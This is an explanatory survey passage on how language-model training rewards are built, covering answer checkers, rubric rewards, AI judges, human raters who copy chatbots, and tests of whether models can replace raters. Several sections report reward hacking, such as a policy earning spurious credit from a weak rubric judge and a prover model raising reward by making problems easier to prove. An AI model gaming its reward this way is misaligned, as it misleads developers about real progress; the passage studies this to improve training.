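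R1-Zero's accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average human competitor's. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, about 5.3 million in total. At ten minutes per answer, the time a WebGPT comparison took, people would have needed almost 900,000 hours to judge them.

However, R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and open-ended questions. The checks had not rewarded readability, consistent language or skill at these tasks. For R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance, a trade-off that no answer key could settle.

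### What the checker leaves to people

A checker gives the same answer the same score every time and doesn't favor long answers. But someone still has to choose the problems, supply the right answers and write the tests, and mistakes in any of these affect every answer the checker scores. Training with Wen and colleagues' programming reward, which used only two simple tests per problem, barely improved correctness.

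A right answer can also rest on bad reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of how developers use lists of criteria, describes work that penalises spurious steps in mathematical solutions.

Formal verification is stricter than running tests because it requires a proof that a program meets a written specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Full proofs are rare at first, so the reward gave partial credit to programs that compiled but failed verification. The model quickly learned to earn more reward, but the paper warns that a higher average could reflect valid syntax, or changes that made the problem easier to prove, instead of better proofs.

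Partial credit alone can rank a model above one that succeeds more often. If a verified program earns 1 point and a program that merely compiles earns 0.3, a model whose programs all compile, with 10% verified, averages 0.37. A second model, with 40% of its programs compiling and 20% verified, averages 0.26, although it succeeds twice as often. Even full verification shows only that a program meets its specification, which may leave out something its author wanted.

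### From a rubric to a reward

For most requests, no program can tell whether an answer is good. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, divided the judgment into smaller questions. Each prompt gets its own *rubric*, a list of criteria with weights, and an AI judge decides whether an answer meets each one. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

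where each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. A checkable problem is the special case with one criterion, a correct final answer. The written principles of 2022 applied to every prompt, whereas these criteria can name the facts that one particular answer needs.

The researchers set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are mistakes to avoid. In an invented example, a user asks whether their father, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can take ibuprofen for a headache. Answer A is short and correct. Answer B is longer and lists warning signs, but it wrongly says that aspirin is a safe substitute, when aspirin also raises the risk of bleeding.

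| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen unless a doctor agrees | 1.0 | met | met |
| Explains the risk of bleeding | 0.7 | met | met |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist about other painkillers | 0.7 | met | met |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Avoids telling him to stop taking warfarin | 0.9 | met | met |
| Reward | 3.6 in total | 3.3/3.6 = 0.92 | 3.6/3.6 = 1.00 |

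The dangerous answer gets the higher reward because no criterion covers its mistake. Suppose a sixth criterion, with a weight of 0.9, requires the answer to avoid recommending another painkiller that promotes bleeding. The rewards then change to 4.2/4.5 = 0.93 for A and 3.6/4.5 = 0.80 for B. A better judge would not have helped, because the judge applied the original rubric correctly.

A gap of 0.08 looks harmless, but the training method can magnify it. Gunjal and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), as DeepSeek did for R1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, 16 in both projects, and each answer's reward r becomes an *advantage*,

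(r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If half of the group resembles A and half resembles B, the advantages are −1 and +1. They would still be −1 and +1 if the gap were 0.8, so in such a group a slight distortion affects the policy as strongly as a large difference does.

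### Do rubrics improve training?

Gunjal and colleagues trained one seven-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 scientific prompts. Language models wrote the rubrics, usually working from a reference answer. The main medical test was HealthBench, 5,000 clinical conversations for which clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria. The researchers also trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 held-out prompts, which let them compare rubrics written by people with rubrics written by models.

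| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives one score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge gives one score after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by clinicians | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the three rubric rows, the judge read the criteria and gave a single score, which worked better overall than adding up weights. The gap between the last two rows is small, even though clinicians' rubrics had an advantage in this test because clinicians had also written the criteria used for scoring. The expert knowledge in a reference answer may therefore matter more than who turns it into a rubric. Generic criteria, such as conciseness and correctness, did worse than criteria written for the particular prompt.

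GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the judge in both training and the tests, so some of the gain could come from learning to score well with that judge. A multiple-choice science exam is a better check because each question has a known answer. On that exam, rubric training beat plain scoring by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same policy with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. They then had three leading models from different companies apply the same rubrics to the results. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and counted how many all three models rejected.

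| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel | New credits that all three panel members rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent improvement late in training came from credit given wrongly. The judge often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or gave credit for a claim that the answer implied but did not state. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. This suggests that Gunjal and colleagues' gains with GPT-4o-mini were probably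 at least partly real, but might not have lasted with longer training.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities, the more of the rubric the policy had absorbed. This measure rose and levelled off along with the panel's scores, while the weak judge's reward kept rising until the end of training.

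### When the list leaves something out

A strong judge did not make up for criteria missing from the rubric. The panel compared answers from the medical policy before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Its members preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

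The weighting of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to criteria that required it to be correct or avoid a fault. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than foreseeing every way an answer could mislead. During training, the policy met more of the criteria for including content and slightly fewer of those for correctness or avoiding faults, while its answers became longer and contained more false claims.

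This evidence is correlational. The judges without a rubric were also models, so their general preferences may differ from people's. On individual criteria, the panel agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but the researchers did not ask people which complete answers they preferred. Gunjal and colleagues had found that removing the pitfall criteria from their rubrics made no difference to the HealthBench score. They suspected that the model-written pitfalls were too vague to catch real mistakes.

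Model-written rubrics also have faults that a reader can spot. In *C2* (2026), researchers checked 80 rubrics from an ordinary model and 80 from one trained to write them for missing requirements, irrelevant criteria and contradictions, without knowing which model wrote each one. The training made rubrics clearer overall, but the share with too many constraints rose from 12.5% to 18.8%.

Developers can repair a rubric before or during training. *Reward Engine* (2026) tests a reward on counterexamples, checks that each repair still handles the earlier counterexamples, and then freezes the result while it is in use. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) has a model propose new criteria from failures that no existing criterion caught, and replace criteria that apply to nearly every attempt. Freezing the rubric keeps scores comparable from week to week but leaves any remaining flaws in place.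 Revising it during training can fix those flaws, as fresh human comparisons did for earlier reward models, but changes the standard partway through.

### Judges that write their own criteria

A *generative reward model* writes a judgment and then a score, while an ordinary reward model outputs only a number. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2025) describes one trained to write principles suited to the request, then criticise each answer against them and score it from 1 to 10.

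This judge was also trained by reinforcement learning, earning +1 if it gave the highest score to the answer that a preference dataset marked as best and −1 otherwise. Preference labels therefore still determine what counts as a good verdict, but they are used to train the judge's reasoning rather than to score the policy directly.

The judge can also take several attempts at the same pair, with different principles each time, and add up the scores. Summing 32 attempts raises the number of possible scores from 10 to 289, so ties become rarer. A second model discards the half that look least reliable. On a group of benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 69.9% for one attempt to 71.0% for 32, and to 72.8% with the filter. GPT-4o scored 71.3%.

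Principles made verdicts more accurate only if the principles were good. When GPT-4o wrote its own, its accuracy on a set of difficult chat questions barely changed, going from 76.1% to 75.9%. It reached 77.8% with principles that had already led to correct verdicts on those questions, but selecting them requires knowing the right answers. The trained judge was also worse at telling which of two answers was objectively correct than an ordinary reward model built on the same base model (59.8% compared with 66.7%), so checkers are still needed. Liu and colleagues tested only the judge's verdicts and left training a policy with it to future work.

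By then, DeepSeek had already used a language model as a judge in training, and its reports from 2024 to 2026 show how the role of preference labels changed. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that gave feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions, with several votes per answer. For R1, DeepSeek returned to a conventional reward model for helpfulness, but trained it on labels from V3. V3 judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random positions. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. Keeping only clear pairs removes many doubtful labels, but it also removes close cases that the reward model could learn from.

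DeepSeek used this reward model's preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because training on them for longer could lead the policy to exploit them.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek has since dropped reward models that output a single number. Rules and test cases still score the easily checked tasks. For the rest, the policy itself judges the answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek reports that this needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but gives no number alongside the claim and no comparison with the older method.

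When one model is both policy and judge, the judge can use everything the policy has learned, but it also has the same gaps in knowledge. If the model has learned something false, it can repeat the error in an answer and then approve it. Human labels or outside checks are needed to catch such errors, and choosing them well matters more when there are fewer of them.

### What developers disclose

The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi has released its training data and code along with its models. Its report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), describes training five copies of the largest model, one each for search, office work, using software tools, scientific reasoning, and following instructions, which included declining to answer when appropriate. Each copy worked on realistic tasks, such as using a search engine or talking with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The developers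 then merged the copies into one model.

Preference pairs still play a minor role. Two of the smaller K2-Horizon models tended to repeat themselves endlessly, so the developers trained them briefly on pairs built from the models' own looping output. The developers apparently treated the looping answer in each pair as the worse one, so nobody had to compare the two.

OpenAI and Anthropic have explained less about the judges behind their rewards than DeepSeek and the Abu Dhabi institute have. Neither the Model Spec nor the announcement of Anthropic's constitution describes these judges in any detail. The detailed accounts from DeepSeek and the Abu Dhabi institute show what is possible, but the largest American companies may divide the work between people, programs and models differently.

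DeepSeek trained R1's safety reward model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. Its report is detailed, but the description of this reward model does not specify whether people or a model labelled the answers.

### The changed work of raters

Clinicians writing criteria for HealthBench had to state in advance what would make an answer good, unlike workers choosing between two summaries.

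Other specialists design the tasks. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the data company Handshake engaged 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers for a project called Stagecraft. The freelancers invent a worker in a field such as soil science or commercial flying, define what that worker must produce, and write prompts that imitate the job. Handshake reviews each submission twice, and OpenAI then reviews it a third time.

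People still rate chatbot replies, though. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, that contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models. They rate and criticise the replies, and check whether a reply flatters the user or presents ChatGPT as human. It makes sense to have people outside the conversation check for flattery, since users' own ratings had helped to produce it in GPT-4o. A *Guardian* article reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* describes thousands of raters who correct Google's models on subjects from medicine to astrophysics and steer them away from harmful replies.

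Some contractors now judge other contractors. Their duties include finding out whether a colleague's work came from a chatbot.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which employ more than ten thousand people. All three said that reviewers may not use AI in their work, and two said that people had lost their jobs for using it. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a dismissal letter, which referred to the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts forbid this and that it removes anyone it catches.

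One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught using chatbots to do their work. This suggests that the practice is familiar, but not how common it is, and nobody knows how many cases go undetected. Reviewers rely on signs such as repetitive wording or very fast work, because the instructions forbid AI-text detection software on the grounds that it is unreliable. If a rater copies only a chatbot's choice between two answers, reviewers have no wording to examine.

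Copying can make labels look better without making them more accurate. Suppose each rater is right 83% of the time, so that two raters agree on 72% of comparisons. If 30% of raters instead copy the same chatbot, which is also right 83% of the time, agreement rises to almost 75%. With many raters per pair, a majority vote would normally remove most errors. But once more than about 40% of raters copy the chatbot, the majority repeats all of the chatbot's mistakes, because too few of the other raters are right to outvote it.

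A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. Agreement checks catch this behaviour better than they catch copying. Dubois and colleagues dropped a rater because of a comparison with GPT-4, but a rater who copied every answer from GPT-4 would have passed it.

Copied labels also distort the tests that developers use to decide whether an AI judge is good enough. For example, a judge might agree with people's own choices 75% of the time and with a similar chatbot's choices 95% of the time. If raters copied 30% of their labels from that chatbot, the judge's measured agreement with "human" labels would rise to 81%.

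## Whether a model can stand in for the people it replaces

OpenAI's contractors can lose their jobs for using a chatbot to judge answers, yet developers use language models as judges in the same kind of training. Both practices can make sense, depending on why the developer wanted a person to choose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles a rater can have.

### Extension, evidence and authority

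A rater can be an *extension* of the system's designers, deciding cases the designers have no time for. The rater should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they disagree with. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and screened raters for agreement with the researchers' own choices.

A rater can also supply *evidence*. Designers who disagree with the rater then have reason to reconsider, because the rater may know something they don't. The evidence can concern a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, or a community's views, such as whether people find a word offensive. Coyne puts Anthropic's first RLHF project in this category because Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

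If raters have *authority*, their choices count because of who they are, as voters' choices do, and the developer has a reason to follow those choices even when it thinks the raters are mistaken. Coyne doubts that a lone rater could have this authority. A group might acquire it if it were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer consented to its authority. Coyne's example is jury learning, a 2022 method that models each annotator separately so that a developer can choose whose judgments count, and in what proportion. The example is imperfect because the developer picks the jury and the method predicts the jurors' votes instead of collecting them.

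Each role calls for different checks. Agreement with the designers is a good test of raters who act as an extension of them, but not of a representative group, whose members may have good reason to disagree. Coyne warns that a company can present its labels as other people's independent judgment while screening raters for agreement with its own staff. The company then appears to share responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping nearly all the control.

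### What each role implies for replacement

Coyne is mainly concerned with what people contribute, so most of the conditions below are inferences from the paper.

When raters act as an extension of the designers, a model can replace them if it applies the designers' standard better than they do. Raters agreed with OpenAI's researchers on 77% of summary comparisons. A judge that agreed with the researchers on 85% of the same comparisons would be a better extension, even if other people disagreed with its choices.

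When raters judge a question of fact, a model can replace them if it is more accurate, but the developer should compare it with the whole panel. A model that is right 90% of the time is more accurate than any one of three independent raters who are each right 83% of the time, but less accurate than their majority vote, which is right 92% of the time.

A judge used to measure a community's preferences has to reproduce the share of people who prefer each answer. If 70% of people prefer answer A, a judge that always picks A correctly identifies the majority's preference but misses the other 30%.

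Accuracy alone cannot justify replacing people who have authority. A model that predicted every vote correctly would still only forecast their decision, just as a perfect opinion poll doesn't replace an election. Coyne describes a way to combine human authority with a model. In Collective Constitutional AI, a variant of Anthropic's method, an outside group chosen to represent the public selects the principles and a model applies them, so the model extends the group's judgment instead of the developer's.

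### Three requests

A single preference label for a summary of an article mixes two questions. The first is whether the article supports each claim in the summary. This is a question of fact, so the most accurate judge should check it. The second is whether the summary leaves out something important, which depends more on the standard the developer has chosen. Coyne recommends separating the two questions and choosing raters, instructions and checks to suit each one.

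Coyne thinks there is no fact about whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and gives weight to the company's interest in how its own product speaks. Raters here mainly extend the company's own judgment, so an automated judge that follows the company's style guide well could replace them. People may still provide useful evidence of what customers like.

If a user asks a chatbot whether abortion is wrong, a model can check whether the answer describes the arguments correctly, but doing this better than human raters would not entitle it to decide which side the chatbot should take. Coyne's closest example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Although the result is a fact, Coyne leaves that choice to people with authority because it raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

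A company could reply that it should make such decisions itself. Coyne accepts one advantage of this, that responsibility stays with the company, but warns of elitism and paternalism. If the company is entitled to decide, a model can apply its decision as well as a rater can. The dispute is then about whether the company has that right, which choosing human raters over an AI judge would not resolve.

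### Whose views AI judges reproduce

When a developer wants evidence of what people in general think, it matters which people the judge resembles. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models with 971 people who had rated short texts for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy on a five-point scale.

They compared whole distributions of ratings because averages can hide disagreement. In one example, four men rated a comment 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5. The researchers measured similarity as

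s = 1 − EMD/4,

where EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the share of ratings that would have to move to make the distributions match, multiplied by the number of steps each moves. The men and women in the example have an EMD of 1, so s is 0.75.

Most models matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters, and college-educated raters better than others. Among models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, this gap between White and Black raters averaged 0.047, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one step. The gaps shrank when the researchers allowed for differences in the number of raters per text, but the order of the groups stayed mostly the same.

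Telling the instruction-trained models to answer as a member of a particular group made their match with Black raters worse, by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness. The next table compares each group's real difference from the average rater with the change that the instruction produced, with offensiveness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Real difference from all raters | Change in the judge's rating |
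|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The judges exaggerated the difference for Black raters and showed a difference for women that was absent from the human ratings. Models without instruction training came closer to each group's ratings when given that group's profile, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction training causes the problem.

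*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares models' judgments of what is reasonable with people's. The models' answers were closer to those of white people and more educated people, as in the ratings study, but also to those of men and older people. Occhipinti and colleagues, however, found almost no gap between men and women, and most of their instruction-trained models were closest to the youngest raters. The evidence is therefore more consistent for race and education than for gender and age.

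In an earlier study of written answers, *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) recruited 3,200 people and asked four models from 2023 to speak as members of 16 groups. When the models answered questions about politics and life in America as non-binary people or people with impaired vision, their answers were often closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to what its members wrote. For example, when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to fully see the crowds at the border.

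The models' answers also varied less than people's. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions, and making its word choice more random produced gibberish before its answers became as varied as people's. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards the most probable text. The results were better for labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a message was toxic. On these, the models did not sound more like outsiders, and the researchers consider replacement acceptable in some cases, such as datasets too expensive to label by hand. But the answers were still too uniform, which matters if a developer wants to know how opinions differ within a group.

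### Different raters, different favourites

Which answers people prefer also depends on whom a developer asks. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people born in 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer.

The ranking of the models changed with the participants' location. One of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation may be chance, because random groups of 100 people also produced quite different rankings.

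The researchers then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Compared with representative groups of the same size, groups of 100 white participants in the US sample tended to choose models that suited the population better on average but suited non-white participants worse. An automated judge could likewise match the average rater more closely while serving a minority worse. When participants chose among up to four models, even the most popular model was their first choice only 45% of the time.

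PRISM is a limited record of public opinion because its participants were English-speaking online workers who skewed white, Western and educated. Ghafouri and colleagues also found inconsistent scores in PRISM, which weakens it as evidence of what people prefer. This inconsistency is less of an objection to giving people authority, since elections also count votes that people might cast differently a week later.

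### Were the paid raters any more representative?

Replacing paid raters with a model may take little away from the public, because developers had rarely consulted the public. About 40 contractors labelled the data for InstructGPT, and Kirk and colleagues say that much of the earlier feedback came from small or biased samples. By Coyne's conditions, such groups had no authority, because developers had neither chosen them to represent the public nor agreed to be bound by them. Coyne adds that if raters only extend the designers' judgment, complaints about an unrepresentative pool are misplaced.

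This is a good answer to the objection that AI judges have taken away people's votes, but it does not make the judges representative. An unrepresentative human pool can also be fixed more dependably, by recruiting people from the missing groups. Asking a model to imitate those groups can make its judgments match theirs less closely, and Occhipinti and colleagues warn against treating imitation as a substitute for recruitment.

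### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for deciding when a model's labels are good enough.

1. At least three people label a sample, typically of 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether that person or the model agrees better with the others. A tie counts for both.
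3. The model beats that person if its share of items, counting ties, is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the model's lower cost, and the researchers suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts.
4. The researcher repeats this for each person. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance lets a model pass even if it does worse than the experts. If the model does at least as well as each expert on 70% of items, and each expert does at least as well as the model on 80%, the difference is 0.1, which is within the allowance of 0.2. With several hundred items, the model would probably pass.

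On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed. None passed on the tenth, a set of comparisons between chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, which was the dataset most like ordinary preference labels. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

The test requires a fixed group of people to label the items, which is uncommon in large preference datasets. The AltRA-Test, the variant by Omar and colleagues, avoids this by drawing a new group of labels for each item. If R is the agreement among people, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, replacing one label in three with the model's may lower it by at most

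0.1 × (1 − R).

On the MultiPref comparisons, R was 0.28, so agreement could fall to about 0.21. With a label from Gemini 3.1 Pro in each group, agreement rose to 0.33.

The AltRA-Test worked well on a set of images with known answers. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This supports using the test when raters report a fact, provided that the people in the comparison are competent. Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could make a model look good by comparing it with weak raters.

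### Why passing does not settle authority

Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always predicts the majority's vote when the task is to choose between categories. Suppose 70% of people choose A on every question and 30% choose B. A judge that always chooses A agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, while two people agree with each other only 58% of the time. The judge gets the best possible score without ever giving the minority's answer. Ignoring the minority is sensible if its members are mistaken about a fact, but not if their views should count. Calderon and colleagues recommend other methods for subjective tasks, where disagreement is part of what researchers want to measure.

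Omar and colleagues suggest running the AltRA-Test separately within each group. They tried this on DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, with 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. A pass in every group is much better evidence than a pooled pass that a judge reflects each group's views, but it doesn't mean that the group has consented to the judge deciding for it.

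The result also means less when people disagree strongly. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass the test once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using it only where agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement on DICES-350 was 0.20.
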